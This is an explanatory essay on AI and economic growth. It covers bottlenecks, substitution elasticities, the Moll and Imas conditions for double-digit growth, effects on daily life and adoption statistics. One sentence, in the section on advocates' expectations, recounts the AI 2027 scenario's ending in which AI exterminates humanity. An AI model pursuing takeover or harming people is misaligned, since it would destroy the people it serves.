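How much a bottleneck matters to a whole economy depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one input with another when prices change. If design work becomes 1% cheaper relative to laboratory work, and firms respond by using 0.5% more of it for each unit of laboratory work, the elasticity is 0.5. Inputs are good substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and poor substitutes when it is below 1, in which case the scarcest input limits output. When the elasticity is zero, people need the inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

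Suppose all tasks in an economy matter equally, and AI starts doing a share *f* of them for free and in unlimited quantities. Everyone who used to do those tasks moves to the remaining ones. If the elasticity between tasks, *σ* (sigma), is below 1, output can rise at most by a factor of

(1/(1 − *f*))^(1/(1 − *σ*)).

| Share of tasks AI does for free | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.61 |
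|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 5.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 345 times |

The last column matches the default setting that Potlogea and Ho describe for the GATE model. At that elasticity, automating 30% of tasks multiplies output by at most 2.5. That increase would add about 20% a year to growth if it took five years, but only 2.3% a year if it took 40. The tasks AI cannot do limit how much output can rise, but the growth rate depends on how fast people hand over the tasks it can do. GATE leaves out that process, which helps explain why it can produce such fast growth while people still do most tasks.

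The table's figures are generous because they assume that a displaced lawyer can become a nurse. If nobody changed jobs, the 2.5 in the last column would be 1.7. Nobody knows the right elasticity, and small differences in it have large effects once AI does most of the work.

### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's time. Musicians' pay has still risen with everyone else's, because otherwise they would take other jobs. In what is now called Baumol's cost disease, work becomes relatively more expensive because its productivity grows more slowly than that of other work.

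Work that does not become more productive slows growth in the whole economy. Suppose 50 of 100 workers make goods and 50 look after people, and everyone wants one unit of care with each unit of goods. If goods workers become ten times as productive while care workers stay the same, nine people can make the goods and 91 can provide care, so total output rises by 82%. Another tenfold improvement in making goods moves eight more workers into care and raises output by only 9%.

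The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) gives the example of televisions, which have become cheap while health care and child care have become expensive. Its other example is a barista in Washington, who earned $17.47 an hour before tips, compared with average pay of two or three dollars in India, even though machines can already pour coffee. Customers with high incomes were willing to pay for a person.

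Charles Jones, whose growth model appears in the previous section, calls the slow tasks "weak links" because growth depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve", however good machines become at everything else. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2025), he and Christopher Tonetti modeled this idea and found that automation would speed up growth very slowly, leaving output only 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than it would otherwise have been. They based the model's parameters on past automation, so the result is much less informative if AI takes over tasks faster than earlier machines did.

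People can also work around a bottleneck. Concerts are still expensive, but a recording of Baumol's string quartet can reach millions of listeners, and most of the music people hear costs them almost nothing. Substitution usually gets easier over decades as people invent alternatives, so an elasticity of substitution measured over a few years probably exaggerates how long a bottleneck will last.

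### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that economic growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline. Benjamin Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics, has bet money on a similar claim. He and Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, still expect AI's capabilities to explode, and they accept that this can lead to explosive economic growth in a textbook model where machines replace workers.

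They argue that such models rely on five assumptions, all of which must hold:

- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.
- Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value.
- Technology improves explosively because AI automates research.

These assumptions aren't independent, since an AI good enough to automate most jobs would also be good at research and at defending computers. Multiplying their probabilities would therefore understate the chance that they all hold. For five assumptions with a 70% chance each, it would give only 17%. We also need to check whether the forecast depends on each assumption.

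### Fast, economy-wide automation

Estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Much of the disagreement is about how many tasks AI will take over. Two 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, make this clear because they use the same formula.

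The formula multiplies four numbers to estimate the ten-year gain in total factor productivity. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out both versions of the formula.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
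| Labour's share of the value produced | 53.5% | 57% |
| **Productivity gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** |

The tenfold gap comes from multiplying the differences in four inputs, for which Aghion and Bunel's numbers are 3, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.07 times as large as Acemoglu's. Acemoglu took his 23% from a study of computer vision, which may be a poor guide to language models. Aghion and Bunel were also much less certain than a single figure suggests, giving a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

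Acemoglu thought even 0.66% might be too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. An easy task has a clear measure of success, such as whether code runs. A hard task, such as deciding how to treat a persistent cough with several possible causes, depends on context and has no agreed measure of success. Assuming smaller savings on hard tasks reduced his estimate to about 0.53%. AI has since become much better at difficult work, so his 2024 figures are probably too low now. But the distinction still matters, because progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer.

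However, the formula cannot test claims about explosive growth, because it is an approximation for small changes and leaves out new products and faster research. Even if AI did every task in the economy for free, Aghion and Bunel's version would give a gain of only 57% over ten years, or 4.6% a year. Economists at Anthropic use a similar formula with larger inputs. In their extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks and reaches 60% of the cases in which people do them by 2030, raising productivity by 13.4% in six years. The MIT Stone Center converts this to 2.1 percentage points a year.

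A slow start also means that growth must be faster later. Income grows tenfold in 15 years if it rises by a steady 16.6% a year. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, it must average almost 25% a year over the next ten. Given how long factories, hospitals and schools took to reorganise in the past, fast automation across the whole economy is the least likely of the five assumptions to hold by the early 2030s.

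### Spending on what AI makes cheap

An industry's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of spending multiplied by its own growth rate. An industry that makes up 10% of spending and grows by 50% in a year adds five percentage points. If its prices then fall until it makes up only 2% of spending, the same 50% growth adds only one point. AI could therefore make legal advice or software almost unlimited without raising measured growth much, because people would spend most of their money on other things.

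Imas expects much of that money to go to what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services that people value partly because a human was involved. In Patel's 2026 interview, *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Imas argued that these would remain scarce when much else was plentiful. Trammell shows in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that even a mild taste for them could keep labour's share of income high. This is because machines can multiply without limit while there is never more than one worker per person, and buyers eventually value each extra machine-made product less.

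He doubts that this will last, because watching a human play takes time away from machine-made alternatives that could be far better in other ways. He also expects many other things to stay scarce, most of which don't depend on human involvement, such as land in a popular city. This would be bad for human performers, but it supports Moll and Imas, since a scarce input limits growth whether or not it is human.

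Weak GDP growth would not necessarily mean that little had changed. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that a future with slower GDP growth may often be the more prosperous one. The assumption about spending therefore matters more for forecasts of GDP than for forecasts of how people will live.

### Buyers and investment

A fall in labour's share of income need not reduce workers' total earnings, at least in the medium term. This weakens a common objection to explosive growth, that workers without wages cannot buy what machines make. In the extreme scenario of Anthropic's economists, labour's share falls from 60% to 45.2% by 2030, but GDP is 32.4% higher than it would have been without AI. Some workers could still lose everything, but Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* that the smaller share and the larger GDP cancel out,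 so workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned anyway.

Full automation could slow growth by leaving too few buyers. *forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a collection by the economist Tom Cunningham, summarises a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI automates all work within 20 years. Growth reaches 18% a year while wages fall by about 85%. The owners of machines would then have to buy most of the output, either to consume it or to build more machines. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that if machines were built mainly to make more machines, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. It also notes that governments and central banks can usually correct a shortage of demand, so a lack of buyers looks more like a cause of recessions than a permanent limit.

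Investment is the more serious problem. In a fully automated economy with unchanging technology, output grows only as fast as the stock of machines and buildings. Suppose that stock is worth three years of output and 5% of it wears out each year. For the economy to grow by 10% a year, annual investment must equal 15% of the stock, or 45% of output. The United States invests about a fifth of its output. China invested more than 40% for much of its period of rapid growth, so such a rate is possible, but no rich democracy has sustained anything close to it in peacetime.

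If machines earned back their purchase price faster, the economy would need to save less. With a capital stock worth only a year and a half of output, saving 22.5% of output would be enough. EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* reports that Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania reached those two growth rates by changing how saving responds to automation.

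### Cyberattacks

*AI #191*, a 2026 issue of Zvi's newsletter, described what was probably the worst day in the history of cybersecurity, after news of a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, leaked a day before the fix was due. Even such a day may not cost the economy much, however. The American government put the worldwide damage from NotPetya, the most expensive cyberattack of the 2010s, at about $10 billion. One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion, so it would take roughly 30 attacks of that size a year, with all the damage falling on American companies, to cancel one percentage point of growth.

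The assumption is stricter than it needs to be, since an economy growing at 12% could absorb heavy losses and still grow at 10%. Attacks could do more harm indirectly. If companies stopped trusting AI systems with their databases and bank accounts, automation would slow everywhere, even in firms nobody had attacked.

### Automated research

Whether automated research accelerates itself depends on the feedback modelled in the previous section. Computing power is an obvious bottleneck, because AI researchers have to run experiments to test their ideas. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that the programme would go about five times faster with ten times the computing power. If that is right, a million extra AI researchers with no extra chips would spend much of their time waiting to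 run experiments.

Trammell and Korinek's review suggests that double-digit growth may not require explosive research if machines can build more machines. So the case against such growth is strongest on automation, spending and investment, and weaker where Moll and Imas add requirements about research and cyberattacks.

### Law

Legal limits often exist for reasons unrelated to whether a machine can do the job. Zvi argues that juries, for example, exist to prevent abuses of power and protect innocent people rather than to be accurate, so a more accurate AI jury would not serve the same purpose. Other limits survive because nobody can organise the change. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish such problems from the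 slow learning of individual users, whose habits change at a fairly predictable pace. Reforms that need many organisations to act together are much harder to predict.

Competition may wear down resistance to AI, but rivals can hold out for a long time. The usual argument is that a hospital, state or country that allows AI to do more will gain patients, businesses or military power, and its rivals will have to follow. In an early sign of this, Utah announced a pilot scheme in January 2026 in which an AI system renews some routine prescriptions without a doctor. But American farmers grow genetically modified varieties on more than 90% of their maize and soybean land, and European Union farmers still grow almost none, about 30 years after the first commercial crops. Competition is probably strongest in defence and in industries that trade across borders, and weakest in local services such as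 schools.

### Liability

Whoever has to answer for an AI's mistakes will want to check its work. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, calls the burden of this checking a "verification tax". Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a brief, and AI drafts one in a minute that takes her four hours to check. She works about 2.5 times faster, but a model that drafts in a second would save her less than another minute. She would gain more from a draft that she can check more quickly.

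Checking AI's work is hard to skip because its errors often look plausible. In April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised after opposing lawyers found invented citations in one of its bankruptcy filings. Frey also cites METR's early-2025 trial, in which the AI tools of the time made experienced programmers 19% slower. He sees a longer-term danger that firms will stop hiring the junior staff who would have learned to check AI's work.

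The need for people to check AI systems' work and take responsibility for it should fall as the systems become more reliable. Hardly anyone checks a spreadsheet's arithmetic, and insurers can cover a risk once they have enough data to price it. Companies that run driverless taxis already take responsibility for their cars without putting a human in each one. The need will probably last longest where mistakes are rare, expensive and slow to appear, because it takes many years to show that a system makes fewer of them than people do.

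### Safety testing

Medical trials are slow for reasons that intelligence cannot remove. A trial of a heart drug has to continue until enough patients have had heart attacks to show whether the drug makes a difference. If researchers need 300 heart attacks and 3% of patients have one each year, a trial with 2,000 patients takes five years, and a trial with 10,000 takes one year. Spending more money to enroll more patients can therefore shorten a trial, but finding out what a drug does after five years still takes five years.

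AI could partly make up for slow clinical trials by choosing better drug candidates. An industry study of the 2010s found that about 8% of drugs that entered human trials won American approval. If AI raised this to 24%, the same number of drugs entering trials would produce three times as many approvals, even if no trial became shorter. Regulators can also accept early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, instead of waiting for survival data, but they have sometimes regretted this when the early sign did not predict longer life.

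### Construction and robots

AI needs power stations and data centres, and a physical transformation of the economy would need far more construction. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 typically came online almost five years after asking to join the grid, compared with less than two years for those completed in 2008. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson estimated in 2023 that an American construction worker produced about 40% less in 2020 than in 1970.

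Determined companies can avoid some of these delays. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI got a large data centre in Memphis running in about four months by using an empty factory and portable gas turbines, though residents and environmental groups objected to the pollution. Such shortcuts are harder to repeat across a country, because the number of empty factories with good power connections is limited.

Several economists in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* doubt that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none has done so. The economist Tamay Besiroglu replies in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown that fast. His reply is stronger than it first appears, because fast-growing Asian economies showed that people can build factories, roads and cities at that pace when they already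 know what to build, and AI might supply that knowledge to rich countries. But those Asian economies also had millions of workers ready to leave farming, and a rich country would need robots to supply that labor.

About 4.7 million industrial robots were in use worldwide in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Almost all do fixed jobs in factories. If a company learned to make robots that could do most manual work, sold 100,000 in the first year and doubled its output every year, it would take ten years to sell 100 million, equal to about 3% of the number of workers in the world. Robots that built other robots could shorten this, as long as mines and chip factories expanded at the same speed. Robots could plausibly relieve the shortage of physical labour, but probably not within a few years of intelligence becoming cheap.

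### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi called skills that people cannot fully explain "tacit knowledge". In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Even the builders did not always know which details mattered.

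Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a company cannot build strong AGI inside a laboratory and then release it, because the system would first need feedback from use in real workplaces. If they are right, slow adoption would delay the development of AI as well as its effects. For example, if hospitals were slow to adopt AI, it would take longer to learn to work in them.

The main reply is that AI can share what it learns. A surgeon's experience mostly stays with that surgeon, but if one copy of an AI masters a job, every other copy can have the same skill at once. AI companies already get feedback from millions of users and can build simulated offices where their systems practice. Self-driving cars had all these advantages and still took more than a decade to become a commercial service, though a mistake in an office usually does less damage than one on a road. The dispute would be easier to settle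 if AI systems started to learn unfamiliar jobs after a few weeks of instruction, as new employees do, without their makers training them separately for each industry.

### How much change a speed limit allows

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none of them decisively rules it out. This conclusion gives little support to a forecast of explosive growth, because several obstacles that are each too weak to prevent it could still make it unlikely together, especially since removing one often leaves others in place.

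But even the sceptics expect great change. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4–5% growth would double incomes in about 15 years, which no country at the technological frontier has achieved in peacetime. The Foundation for American Innovation cites the historian Ian Morris, who observed that growth of 3.5% a year would make the world economy about 30 times larger in a century, and that it could not simply be a bigger version of today's economy. In Britain, income per person grew by less than 1% a year during most of the Industrial Revolution. An obstacle that keeps growth below 10% could therefore rule out explosive growth without ruling out transformative AI.

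## How much would an intelligence explosion change everyday life?

Forecasts about AI often fail to separate what science can do, what the economy produces and how people spend an ordinary day, though each can change without the others. The Moon landings were a huge technical achievement but left most people's routines as they were. The contraceptive pill has always been a tiny part of the economy, yet it changed when women married, had children and started careers. A boom in data centres can raise GDP even though most people never see a data centre.

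### What advocates expect

The most detailed forecast is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He thought that millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could exist as early as 2026. He predicted that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress within five to ten years of the AI's arrival. He expected reliable treatments for nearly all infectious diseases and cures for most mental illness. He also thought that cancer cases and deaths could fall by 95% or more, and that the human lifespan could double to 150 years. If the AI arrived in 2026, all this would happen between 2031 and 2036.

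Some of these predictions go further than a hundred years of ordinary progress would. Amodei notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. A century at that pace would cut them by 87%, and a 95% cut would take almost 150 years. To support the lifespan figure, he points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, but much of that gain came from preventing childhood deaths and cannot be repeated. He accepts that slowing ageing would need different methods, and that it might not be clear by the end of the decade whether they had worked.

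Amodei is more pessimistic about jobs. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he repeated his 2025 warning that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, although he thought the economy might grow by 10–20% a year. He worries that people of lower intellectual ability could become an unemployed or badly paid "underclass". He thinks slow adoption would only delay these effects, because start-ups would either help established companies use AI or replace them.

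*AI 2027* similarly describes most people around 2029 as either going through the motions of their old jobs or living on an "incredibly luxurious universal basic income". In the darker of the scenario's two endings, as summarised by The NESS (2026), a sceptics' website, most people are prosperous and benefit from medical breakthroughs until the AI exterminates humanity, all before the mid-2030s. MacAskill and Moorhouse write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring much longer healthy lives and enough material abundance to give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy. They don't date this, but the technological progress behind it would take about a decade.

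Advocates are less sure about politics. Amodei sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy, since it could make propaganda and surveillance much more effective.

In a canvass of a broader group of experts by Imagining the Digital Future (2026), 82% said that AI would play a significantly larger role in daily life and important social systems within ten years, and 13% said that this was 20 to 30 years away. This is weak support for Amodei's predictions, because a "significantly larger role" could mean the end of most disease or just more conversations with chatbots.

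### How much a day has changed before

In *The end of economic growth*, the economist Robert Gordon (2016) describes how much daily life in the United States changed during an earlier period of rapid invention. In 1870, working-class Americans carried water in from outside, warmed it over an open hearth and bathed in a kitchen tub, some only once a month. By 1940 nearly all urban homes had electricity, 94% had water and sewer pipes, more than 80% had indoor flush toilets and 56% had refrigerators. By 1970 machines did much of the housework, many people worked in air-conditioned buildings, and the two-day weekend and retirement had become normal. Life expectancy at birth had risen from 45 to 72. Kay points out that one British lifetime could have covered the whole change, from horse-drawn transport to aircraft and colour television.

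Gordon thinks progress since 1970 has been much narrower. He considers the microwave oven the only important new kitchen appliance, and cars do what they did before, with more comfort and safety. He accepts that the move from mainframe computers to smartphones was the fastest transition of all. But Americans spent only about 7% of GDP on electronic entertainment, communications and information technology in 2014. He also notes that when Hurricane Sandy cut off power in parts of New York in 2012, people lost their lifts, lights, heating, running water and refrigerators, almost all of them technologies more than two generations old.

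Everyday life changed between 1870 and 1970 without explosive growth. By Gordon's figures, output per hour grew 1.8% a year up to 1920 and 2.8% a year for the next half-century, or about tenfold in all. A tenfold increase in ten years would take growth of more than 25% a year. A change on Gordon's scale within a decade would therefore probably require explosive growth, unless GDP left out most of the benefits.

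Gordon's critics say this is what has happened since 1970. They object less to his account of the earlier period, which The New York Review of Books called "without peer" as a statistical analysis. They complain that he undercounts digital goods and longer lives. In 2017 Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans how much they would need to be paid to go without search engines for a year, and the median answer was about $17,500. Few people could afford that much for search, so the answer is better evidence that they would hate to lose it than of its cash value.

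The point about longer lives is partly right. American life expectancy rose from about 71 in 1970 to 79 in 2024. That is roughly 0.15 years per year, compared with 0.27 in Gordon's special century, so the gains have slowed by nearly half but have not stopped. The critics have a good case that life has improved more than Gordon allows, but they do not refute his observation that somebody from 1970 would know how to use almost everything in a modern kitchen.

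### The hours of an average day

Time diaries help show which parts of a day AI could change. For the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), interviewers asked roughly 6,100 Americans aged 15 and over what they had done the previous day. The table groups the 2025 averages from the Bureau's *Time spent in detailed primary activities*. The survey normally counts travel under the activity it was for, but the table puts all travel in its own row.

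| Activity | Hours per day | How AI could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 9.03 | Very little, except through medicine |
| Leisure, sport and socialising | 4.97 | Software could change the content, but most people want to keep the time |
| Paid work | 3.10 | Software could do desk work, and robots much of the rest |
| Housework, cooking, gardening and repairs | 1.95 | Mostly needs robots |
| Eating, washing and dressing | 1.87 | Very little |
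| Travel | 0.99 | Needs driverless cars or different towns, unless software makes the trip unnecessary |
| Caring for children and adults | 0.52 | Robots could do some physical tasks, but many people would want to keep the rest |
| Shopping and using services | 0.43 | Software could choose and order goods |
| Education | 0.42 | Software could do much of the teaching, but pupils still have to learn |
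| Everything else | 0.71 | Varies, from worship and volunteering to phone calls |

Without robots, software could free about 1.6 hours a day if it took over 35% of paid hours and work travel, all household management (0.17 hours) and all the time spent buying goods (0.30 hours). The 35% is a rough estimate of how much work needs only a computer, based on the share of employed people who did at least some of their work at home on days they worked. The remaining paid work, travel and physical housework take about 4.7 hours, and changing those would require robots, driverless cars or new buildings. Daily routines would therefore change much more if an intelligence explosion soon led to cheap robots.

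Software could change leisure even without freeing any time. Americans spend 3.2 hours a day watching television, playing games and using computers for fun, about three times as long as the desk work in the example. AI that made films and games for each person could affect more of the average day than AI that wrote everyone's reports.

These averages include weekends, students and retired people, so they don't show how much one person's day could change. Full-time employees worked 8.5 hours on the weekdays they worked, and an office worker whose job disappeared would have those hours to fill. People aged 65 to 74 give some idea of how people might spend them. They work 3.6 hours a day less than people aged 45 to 54, have 2.6 hours more leisure and do half an hour more housework. But most of them have pensions and expected to retire, unlike a 30-year-old whose employer has just replaced her.

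The table is a poor guide to the value of better medicine. On average, people spend only nine minutes a day looking after their own health or using medical and care services. Curing most diseases would hardly change the average day, though it would transform the lives of people who are ill and of their families. Amodei says something similar about cures for mental illness, which might not make the world "visibly different on the outside" but might make people's experience of it much better.

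### Is intelligence what daily life lacks?

The essay *To What Extent Is Intelligence the Bottleneck?* argues that people could live through an intelligence explosion and still have to deal with annoying forms and pointless meetings. We already know how to build clean energy, teach children well and prevent traffic deaths, but we lack zoning boards that will approve the plans, voters who will support them, or officials who will risk their careers to try them. A large bureaucracy with a brilliant AI planner might use it to make a better case for what it already intended to do. Many professionals would keep their jobs because clients and regulators want a person to trust or blame, even if AI did 95% of the preparation.

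This is a useful corrective to forecasts that treat every problem as a puzzle, but not all of the essay's examples support it. The essay lists obesity among the problems limited by incentives, culture and habits. Decades of advice about diet and exercise failed to stop obesity from rising in the United States, and then drugs such as semaglutide reduced people's appetites. Gallup's surveys put obesity among American adults at 39.9% in 2022 and 37.0% in 2025, by which time about one in eight said they were taking such drugs to lose weight. The surveys rely on self-reported height and weight, and they can't prove that the drugs caused the fall. Still, an invention seems to have reduced a problem of habit by requiring less effort from people.

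Amodei accepts that laws, habits and the speed of the physical world would limit even a very intelligent AI at first, but he thinks it would gradually find ways around them. He also distinguishes technologies that people can choose for themselves, which most eventually adopt, from those that need a collective political decision, such as nuclear power. By this reasoning, AI should change a person's medicine, entertainment and private paperwork much sooner than the local housing supply or the school timetable. Even paperwork could improve less than expected, because everyone would wait longer if AI appealed every refused claim.

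The essay also sets a very demanding standard for change. It says writing, printing and smartphones did not make life unrecognisable, because people still have jobs, bureaucracies and politics. Americans had all three in both 1870 and 1970, yet few people would call the change between those years small.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people and institutions can't speed up much, but they worry that this might make life more chaotic instead of keeping it familiar. They compare a tenfold acceleration in technology to a world where technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Governments would have far less time to understand each development before they had to respond to it.

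### Habits that changed within a few years

Smartphones are the best recent example of daily habits changing fast, since most American adults got one within about five years. People began to use the same device to find their way, take photographs, book taxis and look for partners, and they could do so without legislatures approving the change or employers reorganising. Michael Rosenfeld and colleagues found that 22% of heterosexual American couples who met in 2009 met online, compared with 39% of those who met in 2017.

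Yet the broad division of the day changed much less. Between 2015 and 2025, the average time Americans spent on games and leisure computer use, including social media, rose from 25 to 37 minutes a day, while socialising fell from 41 to 35 minutes. Online shopping has barely reduced the time Americans spend on shopping travel, which was about 17 minutes a day in 2005, based on the weekday and weekend figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' table, and 16 in 2025.

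The survey probably misses much of the change because it records only a person's main activity at any moment. Someone who looks at a phone throughout dinner and a film reports only dinner and a film. AI assistants could similarly become part of almost everything people do without being the main activity for many hours. A forecast based only on time diaries could then fail even if most people felt that their lives had changed.

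### Benefits that GDP misses

GDP counts what people pay for, at the price they pay. Suppose a tenant uses a free AI instead of paying a lawyer $300 to deal with her landlord. If she saves the money, GDP falls by $300 even though she got the help she needed. If she spends it on a weekend away, GDP stays the same, although she has both the legal help and the weekend. A cheap cure for an expensive disease has the same effect, because spending on the old treatments disappears.

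But the missing benefits are not always large. In late 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of American Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day on average, and they reported being slightly happier. Many still wanted substantial payment to stay away for longer, which suggests that people can demand a lot of money to give up a product they use heavily even if it adds little to their happiness.

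In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, December 2026), the economist Diane Coyle observes that nearly all economic studies of AI examine how far it will raise productivity, and few consider what the extra output would be for. In her view, growth comes from solving problems that people care about, and a technology's abilities have no economic value until they meet somebody's needs.

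Coyle's main example is a monastery scribe in 1450, who took about two years to copy an illuminated manuscript. On seeing a printing press, he might have predicted that printing would become the main source of economic growth. Printing helped bring about religious wars, modern science and mass literacy, but it now makes up 0.5% of British GDP. Electricity generation makes up about 2%. In the mid-19th century, people had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late 20th century, they had to work less than half a second. Coyle expects AI to follow the same path. Like Imas, she thinks value will shift towards human relationships, and perhaps towards things made by hand.

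This is a convincing account of what an economy looks like after a technology becomes cheap. It is much less informative about how fast the change could be or how much it would matter at home. Electricity accounts for only 2% of GDP, but most of the conveniences that New Yorkers lost in 2012 depend on it. Coyle's question does help separate forecasts that sound equally impressive. A cure for dementia would meet a need that millions of families already have, whereas unlimited marketing copy would not.

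### Upheaval without fast growth

Daily life could also change quickly for the worse. Coyle notes that Anthropic's most extreme economic scenario combines 15.4% annual growth with 12% unemployment, and 18% among people who do "cognitive" work. Since the Second World War, American unemployment has exceeded 12% only briefly, in 2020.

High unemployment could also come without the growth. Euronews (2026) describes a scenario in which AI replaces office workers, who then compete for lower-paid jobs and push wages down. In it, the American economy enters a recession by mid-2027, and unemployment passes 10% by 2028. The scenario doesn't show that this outcome is likely. Unemployment also reached 10% in October 2009, so the scenario is severe but not unprecedented, although workers in 2009 could hope to get similar jobs back.

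For the people affected, losing a job can matter more than any new product. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter (2009) studied men in Pennsylvania who lost long-held jobs in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly in manufacturing. Their death rates were 50–100% higher than expected in the year after the layoff, and still 10–15% higher 20 years later. Young office workers might recover better than these men did. Even workers who keep their jobs may put off buying a home or having a child if they think AI will replace them soon.

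Political upheaval can change daily life even faster. After the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, East Germans soon had a new currency, new laws and new schoolbooks, and many lost jobs that the state had guaranteed. Births fell by about 60% within five years. None of these changes depended on a new invention, and they happened while the East German economy shrank by roughly a third.

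## How fast is AI spreading, and what has it changed so far?

If AI will change work and daily life as much as its advocates expect, surveys and economic statistics should already show early signs. Surveys show that people have adopted generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, faster than they did computers or the internet. Its effects on output and employment are small by comparison, and hard to separate from those of other changes since 2022.

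### Users compared with computers and the internet

One of the most detailed records of AI use is the Real-Time Population Survey, which questions about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 online each quarter. Workers answer separate questions about using generative AI for their job and outside it, while people without a job answer a single question. Bick, Blandin and Deming report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* that the share using it for any purpose rose from 44.6% in August 2024 to 61.8% in May 2026. They had first estimated the August 2024 share at 39.4%, then revised it up by about five points.

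The same three economists compared AI with earlier technologies by measuring time from each one's first mass-market product. They date the personal computer from IBM's model of August 1981, the internet from April 1995, when it opened fully to commercial traffic, and generative AI from ChatGPT in November 2022. The table compares their latest AI figures with the older figures in the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). The internet figures cover all ages, and the others cover people aged 18 to 64.

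| Technology | Share of Americans using it, by time since launch |
|---|---|
| Generative AI | 46% after 2 years, 56% after 3, 62% after 3.5 |
| Internet | about 20% after 2 years, about 40% after 5, 75% after 20 |
| Personal computer | 20% after 3 years, about 40% after 12, 66% after 20 |

If we counted generative AI from 2020, when OpenAI first offered its GPT-3 model to developers, its lead over the internet would be smaller but would not disappear. Part of the lead comes from price. IBM's first personal computer cost $1,565 without a monitor, whereas anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free.

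AI's lead over computers was smaller at work. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* reports that 28% of workers used generative AI on the job after two years, close to the 25% who used computers at work three years after the IBM PC's launch. By May 2026, 45% of workers used AI for their jobs. Computers reached about that level in 1993, 12 years after the IBM PC, according to *Computing Inequality* (1998) by David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated in November 2026, lists two surveys that show AI use at work still growing and one that shows it falling.

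### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked about AI used in "producing goods or services". It now asks about AI used in any business function. A bakery that used AI only to write its advertisements would probably answer no to the old question and yes to the new one, so the results from before and after the change do not form one continuous series.

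On the new question, the share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in late September and early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of U.S. Census Bureau data by the consultancy Kent Applied. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a range of 17% to 20% for December to May.

These figures count all firms equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, showed that the share among businesses with at least 250 employees was 40.7% by October 2026, averaged over six surveys. His chart updated one that the investment company Apollo had published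 in September 2025, when AI use at large companies seemed to be falling. Their use of AI has risen steadily since the new question began, so the apparent decline was a poor guide to the following year.

Firms have predicted their own AI adoption fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and about that share were using it at the end of June, according to an April note from the Federal Reserve (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months, slightly below the share using it by early October.

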